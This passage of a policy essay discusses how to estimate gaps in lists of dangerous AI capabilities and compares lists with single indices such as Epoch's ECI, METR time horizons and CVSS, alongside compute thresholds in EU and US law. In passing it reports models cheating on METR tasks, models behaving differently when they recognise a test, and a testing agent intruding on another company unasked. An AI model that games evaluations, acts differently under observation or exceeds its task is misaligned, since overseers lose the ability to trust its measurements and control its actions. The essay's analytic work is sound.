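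The combined taxonomy was incomplete too. In 2025 the MIT team added a 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, for harms that arise when AI systems interact. If each framework had an independent 34% chance of mentioning any given subdomain, the chance that all 43 would omit a particular one would be 0.66^43, or about one in 57 million. That assumption is unrealistic because some subjects are much easier to overlook than others, and people who write frameworks read each other's work. Some of the 43 may also have mentioned multi-agent risks, which the team would then have filed under other headings.

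The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) reports that later versions added 31 frameworks and roughly 1,100 risk categories, which led to only one new subdomain. This could mean that the top-level headings are almost complete, or that they are so broad that nearly any risk fits under them.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they haven't seen. If most species turn up in many surveys, another survey probably won't add much. If many turn up only once, there are probably more to find. The Chao2 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a number:

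estimated total = S + ((m − 1) / m) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

For lists of AI capabilities, S is the number of different capabilities on at least one list, m is the number of lists, Q1 is the number of capabilities on exactly one list, and Q2 is the number on exactly two.

If 12 lists name 20 capabilities between them, with six named once (Q1) and three named twice (Q2), the estimated total is 20 + (11/12) × 36/6 = 25.5, so five or six capabilities are probably missing from every list. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples replaces the last fraction with Q1 × (Q1 − 1) / (2 × (Q2 + 1)) and gives 23.4. Neither estimate is precise with numbers this small.

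Copying between lists makes the estimate too low. If someone copies three of the six capabilities that had each appeared on only one list into another list, Q1 falls to three and Q2 rises to six. The estimate drops from 25.5 to 20.7, even though nobody has looked anywhere new. Using different names for the same capability can make the estimate too high. If an editor counted Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's labels for AI research as three capabilities, each would seem to appear on few lists, and the estimate would rise.

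Both problems appear in real data. This count uses METR's summary of what the twelve developer frameworks covered in December 2025. It includes harms and outcomes as well as capabilities because the frameworks cover all three.

| Subject | Frameworks that cover it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | 6 |
| AI research | 6 |
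| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Autonomy, including replication | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Insecure code | 1 |

Chao2 estimates that there are 10.6 subjects in total, based on the ten in the table, of which two are named once and three are named twice. That would mean the developers have left out less than one subject, which is too low, because Shevlane and colleagues' list alone has at least two that aren't in the table, political strategy and long-horizon planning. The obvious reason is that developers copy each other. They have read each other's frameworks since 2023, and OpenAI credits Meta's as a source for its criteria.

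The estimate also depends heavily on how an editor groups the headings. The table combines Magic's "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" with Microsoft's "Advanced Autonomy". Counting them separately gives 11 subjects, four named once and two named twice, and raises the estimated total to 14.7. This one debatable decision changes the estimated number of missing subjects from less than one to almost four. Editors could publish the estimate as a rough minimum, along with the table, but they shouldn't use it to declare the list nearly complete.

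No estimator can find a danger that nobody can yet conceive of. The method relies on capabilities that a few people have noticed and most have not, so a capability that has no chance of appearing on any list doesn't affect the overlaps between lists. Twelve police forces listing types of crime in 1930 might have agreed on every item, but none would have included breaking into a computer.

Editors could reduce the copying by asking four or five teams with different backgrounds, such as microbiologists, fraud investigators and military planners, to spend a week writing their own lists before looking at the existing one. The teams would still share some assumptions because they read the same news, but overlaps between their lists would be more informative than overlaps between lists from companies in the same industry. The teams might also think of capabilities that are not on the list, which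 matters more than a better estimate.

### Ways to search

Most developers look for dangerous capabilities by threat modelling. They start with a harm and work backwards through the steps that lead to it, asking whether a model could help with each. Google DeepMind, in a passage quoted by METR, identifies "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and then the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent and writes one or more scenarios for each. In biology, for example, it separates small groups with little skill from well-resourced experts.

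Threat modelling could have found the cryptography entry. Anyone who starts with "a hostile government reads a bank's encrypted records" soon has to ask whether a model could break the encryption. But the method depends on someone choosing the right harm to start from, which limits it to foreseeable harms. Developers also tend to model threats from the products they sell. The Emirati company G42 notes that researchers have done less work on evaluating biological design tools (specialised models that work with things like proteins) than on evaluating language models. A list built only from chatbot makers' frameworks could easily leave such tools out.

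In open-ended testing, testers give a capable model tools, time and a broad goal, and watch for anything they didn't expect. The Hugging Face intrusion came to light in roughly this way, since OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test and hadn't asked its models to attack another company. A scripted test would be much less likely to reveal something like that. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has helped to write playbooks that imitate known attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Defenders can run these playbooks against different models to check protections, but whoever writes a playbook has to know the attack already.

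The main drawback of open-ended testing is the time it takes to read the results. An agent may produce thousands of pages of records, and most of the surprises in them will be harmless mistakes. Testers can use another model to pick out the interesting parts, but it may overlook the same things they do. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently during one. If testers find nothing, a different team, a different model or more time might still turn something up.

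Incident reviews take less work because the events have already happened. MITRE found new techniques in the review of OpenClaw incidents that Sundar describes. The MIT repository's December 2025 additions include a framework based on 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents and another based on 135 chatbot incidents. Collections like these can correct the assumptions of people who have only worked in a laboratory. But they leave out dangers that haven't happened yet, and they under-represent successful spies, who try not to be noticed.

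Editors then need somewhere to record suspected capabilities that don't yet qualify for an entry, such as a watch list. ATLAS's maturity labels are a good starting point. MITRE calls a technique Feasible if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A capability watch list should go one step below Feasible and accept a written explanation of how a capability could lead to harm, with no demonstration, as OpenAI's research categories partly do. Unlike a provisional entry, a watch-list item wouldn't need a finished definition or a vote.

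The EU code already requires developers to define, for each systemic risk, at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. This stops a company from ending its scale just above its current product, but it works only for risks the company has already identified.

A watch list can easily fill up with old speculation, so the editors could remove an item after two years if nobody has added evidence or an argument. Its number and text would stay in the archive. If the details are dangerous, as they often would be in biology, the editors could publish only a number and a general subject, as they would for a proposed entry. Developers may object that journalists will treat every item as a confirmed danger. This would probably happen sometimes, but labels such as "no demonstration" would reduce the damage.

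The easiest way to find missing capabilities is to log results that fit the list poorly. Whenever testers file a result, they would record whether the entry fits well, partly or badly, and what it leaves out. The editors would review an entry after, say, three organisations had reported the same problem with it. This works best if "none of these" is always an option, especially when a program sorts the results, because a classifier limited to a fixed set of labels will assign one even when none fits.

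Questions about single actions would not have caught the missing entry in ATT&CK, because each of the spying group's 30 techniques fitted well enough. The form therefore also needs a question about the whole case: "Would someone who read only these labels understand what was unusual?" An honest analyst would have answered no for the spying campaign. Two people could also label a sample of cases separately, since frequent disagreement usually means that a definition is vague or an entry is missing. Busy testers may not want to spend time on all this, and many will tick "fits well" to finish the form. Checking a random 5% of cases would give the editors some idea of how often that happens.

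Outsiders may see gaps that the editors and developers miss, but they need a reason to write them up. MITRE offers public credit in its notes for version 20 of ATT&CK, which thank twelve contributors, three of them from the Japanese technology company NEC or its Indian branch. Credit is probably enough for people whose employers value it. It is less likely to attract a hospital microbiologist or a retired fraud investigator who has never heard of ATT&CK, but a payment of a few thousand dollars might. Such people's ideas would overlap least with what is already on the list.

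The host should pay for useful work, such as identifying a new path to harm, writing a test that others can repeat, or thoroughly documenting a case that fits no existing entry. If it paid for each accepted entry, contributors could earn more by splitting one capability into five. Rejected proposals could earn a smaller sum if they exposed a real ambiguity. The editors would still have to read a lot of weak submissions, many written with AI. Payment also won't release people who work for AI developers from their confidentiality agreements. Those who have seen something worrying need a legal right to tell the editors, which only their employers or lawmakers can give them.

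## Summarising capability in one number

All of these searches depend on someone recognising a new capability. An overseer who doubts they will can also watch a scalar summary, a single number for a model's overall capability. If the number jumps, the model can probably do things that earlier ones couldn't, even if the list has no entries for them. Two of the best-known summaries are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and METR's time horizon.

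### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks separate models well only for a while, after nearly every model fails them and before nearly every model passes. As a result, models from different years have often taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents a way to "stitch" the tests together. Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is stronger, and this makes it possible to compare the difficulty of tests 1 and 3, even though neither model took both.

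Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its formula from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

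Epoch estimates all these values together by finding the combination that best fits the models' actual scores. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information. The index included 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch alone controls the index.

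The scale is arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. According to the formula, a model at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can no longer distinguish between the best models.

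Epoch now calculates the index using Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best guess. Bogaart and colleagues can therefore say that Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A simple ranking would place Astra above both models without showing this difference in certainty.

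An index score needs a date, just as an entry in a list does. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by the Epoch researcher Lee, gave Astra 166, three points below its November score. The new statistical method moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average, so new benchmark results may account for some of the difference. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift slightly even when its own results haven't changed, because Epoch refits the whole table each time. A contract that uses a threshold such as "ECI above 170" should therefore specify the edition of the index.

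### METR's time horizon

METR fits a very similar curve, but it measures the difficulty of each task directly. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people with relevant expertise on each task and runs the model about eight times on each. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the index's notation, D would be the logarithm of the time a person needs and C the logarithm of the model's horizon.

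METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its odds of success halve each time a task's length doubles. Its odds are then two to one on a six-hour task and four to one, or 80%, on a three-hour task. This "12-hour model" would fail one time in five at a job that takes a person three hours. That failure rate might be unacceptable to an employer but tolerable to an attacker who can try a hundred times.

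When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated a much shorter doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

That pace seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is to be expected, because overstating every task's length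 by half would make every horizon too long by half but leave the doubling time unchanged. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the trend as well.

The index provides a rough check on METR's doubling time. Epoch AI finds that the highest scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure. Both groups measure many of the same models, so the agreement supports the estimated pace of progress but doesn't show that either number tracks danger.

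Estimates of individual models' horizons have become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the estimate depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

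METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The best models have still improved at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it, but judgements like these are hard to convert into hours.

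A horizon measured on tidy tasks can also be much longer than the horizon on ordinary work. Claude Fable 5.2 is 19 points above Opus 4.6 on the Epoch index. At five points per doubling, its horizon would be about 14 times as long, or 168 hours, with a range of 74 to 922 hours from the interval for Opus 4.6 alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares conversions like this with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

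This is a serious objection to reading the time horizon as "how long an AI can work", but it is less clear how far it applies to dangerous capabilities. An intruder finds out at once whether a stolen password works, so much of a cyberattack is more like METR's automatically checked tasks than like office work. Growing a virus is less like those tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already looked beyond software and found very different horizons for different kinds of work, with much shorter ones for operating a computer through its screen.

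### Is there one thing to measure?

The Epoch formula gives each model a single number, C, and would do so even if models differed in ten unrelated ways. How well that number summarises capability depends on how strongly benchmark scores correlate across models.

Researchers usually test this with principal component analysis. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for the weighted mix of columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. If it accounts for most of the variation in the table, a model's position on it is nearly enough to predict the model's individual scores. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this for dozens of publicly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first component explained about 80% of the variation, and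 the first three together about 97%.

In Epoch's own 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham again found one dominant component, to which nearly every benchmark contributed in the same direction. The second component, which he named after Anthropic's Claude models, separated models that were strong at acting as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite pattern.

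The 2026 scores look similar. Epoch calculates separate versions of its index for some subjects, and Lee found that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering, so someone using the general index to choose a model for programming would have picked the wrong one. But the three-point gap in software engineering is only about eleven weeks of progress at the current rate, and the 90% intervals for recent models are often six points wide. Leading models released in the same season seem to be roughly alike in these subjects.

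Some of this agreement comes from mixing old models with new ones. Among children aged two to twelve, taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary among children who are all ten. A table that covers several years of AI models will show a strong general factor for the same reason, since newer models are better at nearly everything. An overseer comparing two models released in the same month needs the correlation among models of similar age, which could be much weaker.

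The other problem is that a factor can only summarise the benchmarks in the table. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a cyber version. So the general index doesn't summarise a model's dangerous capabilities, and it can be a guide to them only if they closely follow general capability.

### Whether dangerous capabilities follow

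Open-weight models trail closed ones by about the same time on the cyber index as on the general index. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores highest on the cyber index among models whose weights anyone can download. Its score matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had a score of 152 on the general index in June 2026, a level that closed models first passed about seven months before. The comparison is loose because it uses two different versions of GLM. The lag is short enough to matter, since in Epoch's tests GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

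Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is an exception. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts it seven months ahead of the trend on the cyber index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the public argument over whether Mythos was special arose because some testers had used an early checkpoint that was barely better than GPT-5.5.

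Even the cyber index combines finding flaws with exploiting them, which the draft entries DC-0017 and DC-0018 keep separate. Most of its benchmarks test exploitation, where Epoch AI found a clear jump. The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, tried Mythos, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A defender mainly interested in finding flaws would have learned little from the seven-month lead.

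In biology, developers can separate a dangerous capability from the rest. Without intervention, hazardous knowledge seems to rise with general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, were strongly correlated with a general capability score. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), researchers trained several models from scratch after filtering texts on dangerous biology out of the training data. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks, so a general index would have shown almost no difference between them. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. However, these were small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

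Deliberate training can instead make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also from 2025. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and prompting increased it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The study measured changes in political opinion after a conversation, which fall short of severe harm and can also result from honest argument. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is closer to what people fear from manipulation.

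Safeguards also make scores harder to interpret. If a model refuses to attempt a cyber task, a benchmark normally records a failure, even though someone who gets past the safeguard may find the capability intact. Filtering, which removes knowledge from the model, could produce the same low score.

So a model's general capability gives a reasonable first estimate of a dangerous capability, as long as nobody has worked on that capability in particular. The estimate is less reliable for models specially trained for attacks, which are among those an overseer would most want to know about.

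### Two models with the same index

The Epoch formula shows how large the error can be. Take two models with the same general capability, C = 1, on a simplified scale. They could also have used the same amount of training compute. A cyber benchmark has slope a = 2 and difficulty D = 2, so each model's expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (1 − 2))) = 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12, or 12%.

The developer of the second model then trains it on thousands of exercises in writing exploits. Its ability at other tasks stays the same, but on cyber tasks it now performs like a model with C = 2. The exponent becomes zero, so its expected score rises to 50%. A third developer filters cyber material out of the training data, so its model performs on cyber tasks like a model with C = 0.

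| Model | General capability | Effective capability on cyber tasks | Expected cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 12% |
| Trained for cyber | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Filtered | 1 | 0 | 2% |

If the index includes no cyber benchmark, all three models have the same score. If one of its 41 benchmarks is a cyber benchmark, and for simplicity all count equally, the specially trained model gains 1/41, or about 0.02. Nobody would notice such a small gain in the index, even though the model's chance of success has more than quadrupled.

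The example understates how much detail the index loses, because it treats cyber capability as a single quantity. The evidence on Mythos suggests that finding flaws and exploiting them can improve at different rates. A capability profile loses detail in the same way when its entries are too broad, so a longer list of numbers isn't automatically more informative than a single number.

### How security uses both forms

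Computer security uses both lists and numbers. CWE classifies types of flaw, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an international association of security teams called FIRST, rates the severity of a particular vulnerability from 0 to 10. A person scoring a flaw answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much the attack could damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

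In the simplest case, version 3.1, which is still common, adds a score for exploitability to one for impact and rounds up. A flaw that anyone can easily attack over the internet gets 3.89 for exploitability. If it exposes all the data on a system but does no other damage, it gets 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 for impact. The total of 7.49 rounds up to 7.5. A flaw that only shuts the system down completely also gets 7.5, even though, for a hospital, losing access to every record during an operation is a very different disaster from having every record published.

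CVSS partly makes up for this by publishing the answers next to the score, in a short code called a vector. The hospital can look up whether a 7.5 concerns confidentiality or availability. Attaching this small profile to the single number adds almost no work for readers.

Many organisations use the CVSS base score to decide what to repair first, although FIRST's guide says that it measures severity, not risk. A severe flaw that no attacker exploits may matter less than a moderate one that criminals are using today. Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University also objected, in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), that nobody had properly justified the formula and its weights. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the formula with a method that sorts the possible answers into 270 groups, which experts ranked. The scores still depend on judgement, though the new method makes that judgement more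 explicit.

Scorers are also inconsistent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 people to rate vulnerabilities that they had rated before, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings the second time. Some people would like to give each dangerous AI capability a severity score too, but "helps a novice plan a biological attack" would probably be much harder to rate consistently than a flaw in a web server.

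MITRE combines the list and the number in its yearly CWE Top 25, a ranking of the most dangerous types of weakness. It counts how many recent vulnerabilities belong to each CWE entry, takes their average CVSS score, puts both figures on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

score = 100 × (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count) × (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

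Suppose the counts run from 1 to 5,001 and the CVSS scores from 2 to 10. Weakness A has 1,501 vulnerabilities with an average severity of 8. Its frequency is 1,500/5,000 = 0.30, its severity is 6/8 = 0.75, and its score is 100 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5.

| Weakness (made-up figures) | Vulnerabilities | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,501 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 22.5 |
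| B | 5,001 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 37.5 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

B ranks above A because it is so common, which makes sense for a company deciding what to teach its programmers. C scores zero despite having the maximum severity. Scoring dangerous AI capabilities this way would work very badly, because the ones people worry about most have few incidents or none. Anthropic avoided this problem by adding the parts of its risk score. But any formula that counts past incidents will understate a capability that nobody has misused yet.

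### What a single number does better

A single number doesn't require a panel to agree on entries. When the editors in the earlier example split DC-0017 in two, the average number of dangerous capabilities per model rose by 30%, although no model had changed. An index built from benchmark scores would have stayed the same. The people who run an index still have to choose benchmarks, and when METR changed its tasks, some models' time horizons shifted by more than half. But a small team can make that choice and refit the old data without asking a hundred laboratories to refile their results.

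A single number is also much better at showing trends. Individual benchmarks don't last long enough, and a profile with thirty entries would produce thirty lines, many with gaps. Epoch AI used its index to show that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. The dates and sizes don't match closely, but both results are consistent with a real change at about the time reasoning models appeared.

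Outsiders can partly check such a trend. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was that the scores of Anthropic's models on the Epoch index had been rising about twice as fast as before. Anyone can look at those scores, but they don't show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research.

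Public scores can overstate a model's capability because developers can train for the tests. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Epoch runs some evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which limits how much a company can gain by reporting only its best results.

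The most interesting use of a single score is to warn of dangerous capabilities that the list doesn't yet include. Extending the 14-point annual trend from GPT-5 gives about 168 for November 2026, so Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point, but a model that far ahead is a good candidate for open-ended testing, because the people who wrote the current list had weaker models in mind. The subject indexes can narrow the search a little. For example, Astra's record score in mathematics might have led someone to investigate whether strong mathematical ability could threaten encryption, some time before Anthropic published its attack on lattice problems.

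This warning works only when a model improves broadly. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A biological design tool that works only with proteins can't be tested on most of the 41 benchmarks, so it would probably never get the four results needed for a score.

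## Which form suits which decision

A law that covered only models above a certain Epoch score would leave out even a very dangerous protein-design tool, because such a tool would probably never get a score. Choosing which developers to cover is the first of several decisions for lawmakers, and a number that works for one may not help with the next.

### Which developers the law covers

The EU and California both start with training compute. The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is 10^26. Some of the heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

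A developer can estimate compute before it starts training, which is a big practical advantage. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year which developers SB 53 should cover. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether this is simple to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. A list of capabilities would fail the first test, because a developer can't test a model's capabilities before training it.

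Compute thresholds weaken over time because, as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed them. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, 10^25 operations take 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. If the price halves, any company with $7 million to spend can train a model that reaches the EU's threshold.

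Better training methods let capable models stay below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that trend has continued for the 36 months since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, developers now need about 23 times less compute (2^(36/8)) to match a 10^25 model of that time. They would need about 4.4 × 10^23 operations. The paper's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a reduction of anywhere from 6 to about 150 times. The paper measured text prediction rather than dangerous capabilities, so this is only a rough guide.

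Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while working on a problem, which matters much more for reasoning models than it did for the models of 2023. SB 53 sensibly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but its definition doesn't mention the compute used for a larger model whose answers a smaller one learned from.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. For this reason, even a rule based on compute has needed a short list of subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

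The EU's rule is more flexible than California's because its threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. In California the threshold is part of the definition, so a model below it isn't a frontier model, whatever its capabilities. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, might have been easier to keep current. A California Assembly analysis describes a proposed amendment that would have let a state agency update the definition from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature.

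The power to update a threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The Commission can change the 10^25 compute threshold without a new act of parliament, and can add benchmarks and other indicators. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that prioritized a review of the threshold but listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it, though experts and EU governments had urged it to.

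The delay matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A compute threshold is still the best first filter, provided a regulator can raise it regularly and designate particular models that fall below it. The public list would help with those designations. For example, a regulator that wanted to designate a small protein model could cite the entry and level the model had reached.

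### Which tests and safeguards the law requires

The compute threshold only determines which developers a law covers. Lawmakers have written short lists of risks to indicate what those developers should test for.

| Text | Risks it names | Who can revise the list |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | The Commission's AI Office can start a review with developers and experts |
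| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of its developer or user | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | The legislature, since the definition is in the statute |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; unintended access to technical systems | The signatories, by agreement |

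The two state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they share this definition and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. This is convenient for developers, but it also means the two laws share any gaps.

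Their cyber clause has such a gap because it covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs a model step by step while it finds and exploits flaws in a power company's network, the clause arguably doesn't apply, though the resulting blackout would be just as bad. The draft entry DC-0017, by contrast, covers finding flaws whether the model works alone or helps a person.

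An earlier version of California's SB 53 came closer to a capability list, with a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities". According to a later California Assembly analysis, amendments folded this into "catastrophic risk". The final law still requires large developers to describe how they define and assess capability thresholds, but each developer chooses its own. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, including the compute threshold. Its review doesn't cover the list of risks, which will stay the same unless legislators change it.

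Even a crude legal list can keep a company addressing a risk after it has lost interest. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. But Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law, and SB 53 names both kinds of weapon. Manipulation probably returned to an OpenAI document in May for a similar reason, since that document covers the EU code, which names manipulation.

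But Williams and Freund also point out that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on developers' frameworks. The lawmakers may therefore have overlooked the same risks as the developers, and none of the four texts in the table mentions attacks on cryptographic methods. The EU code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names.

The White House accord is voluntary and has the least detail. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The six companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

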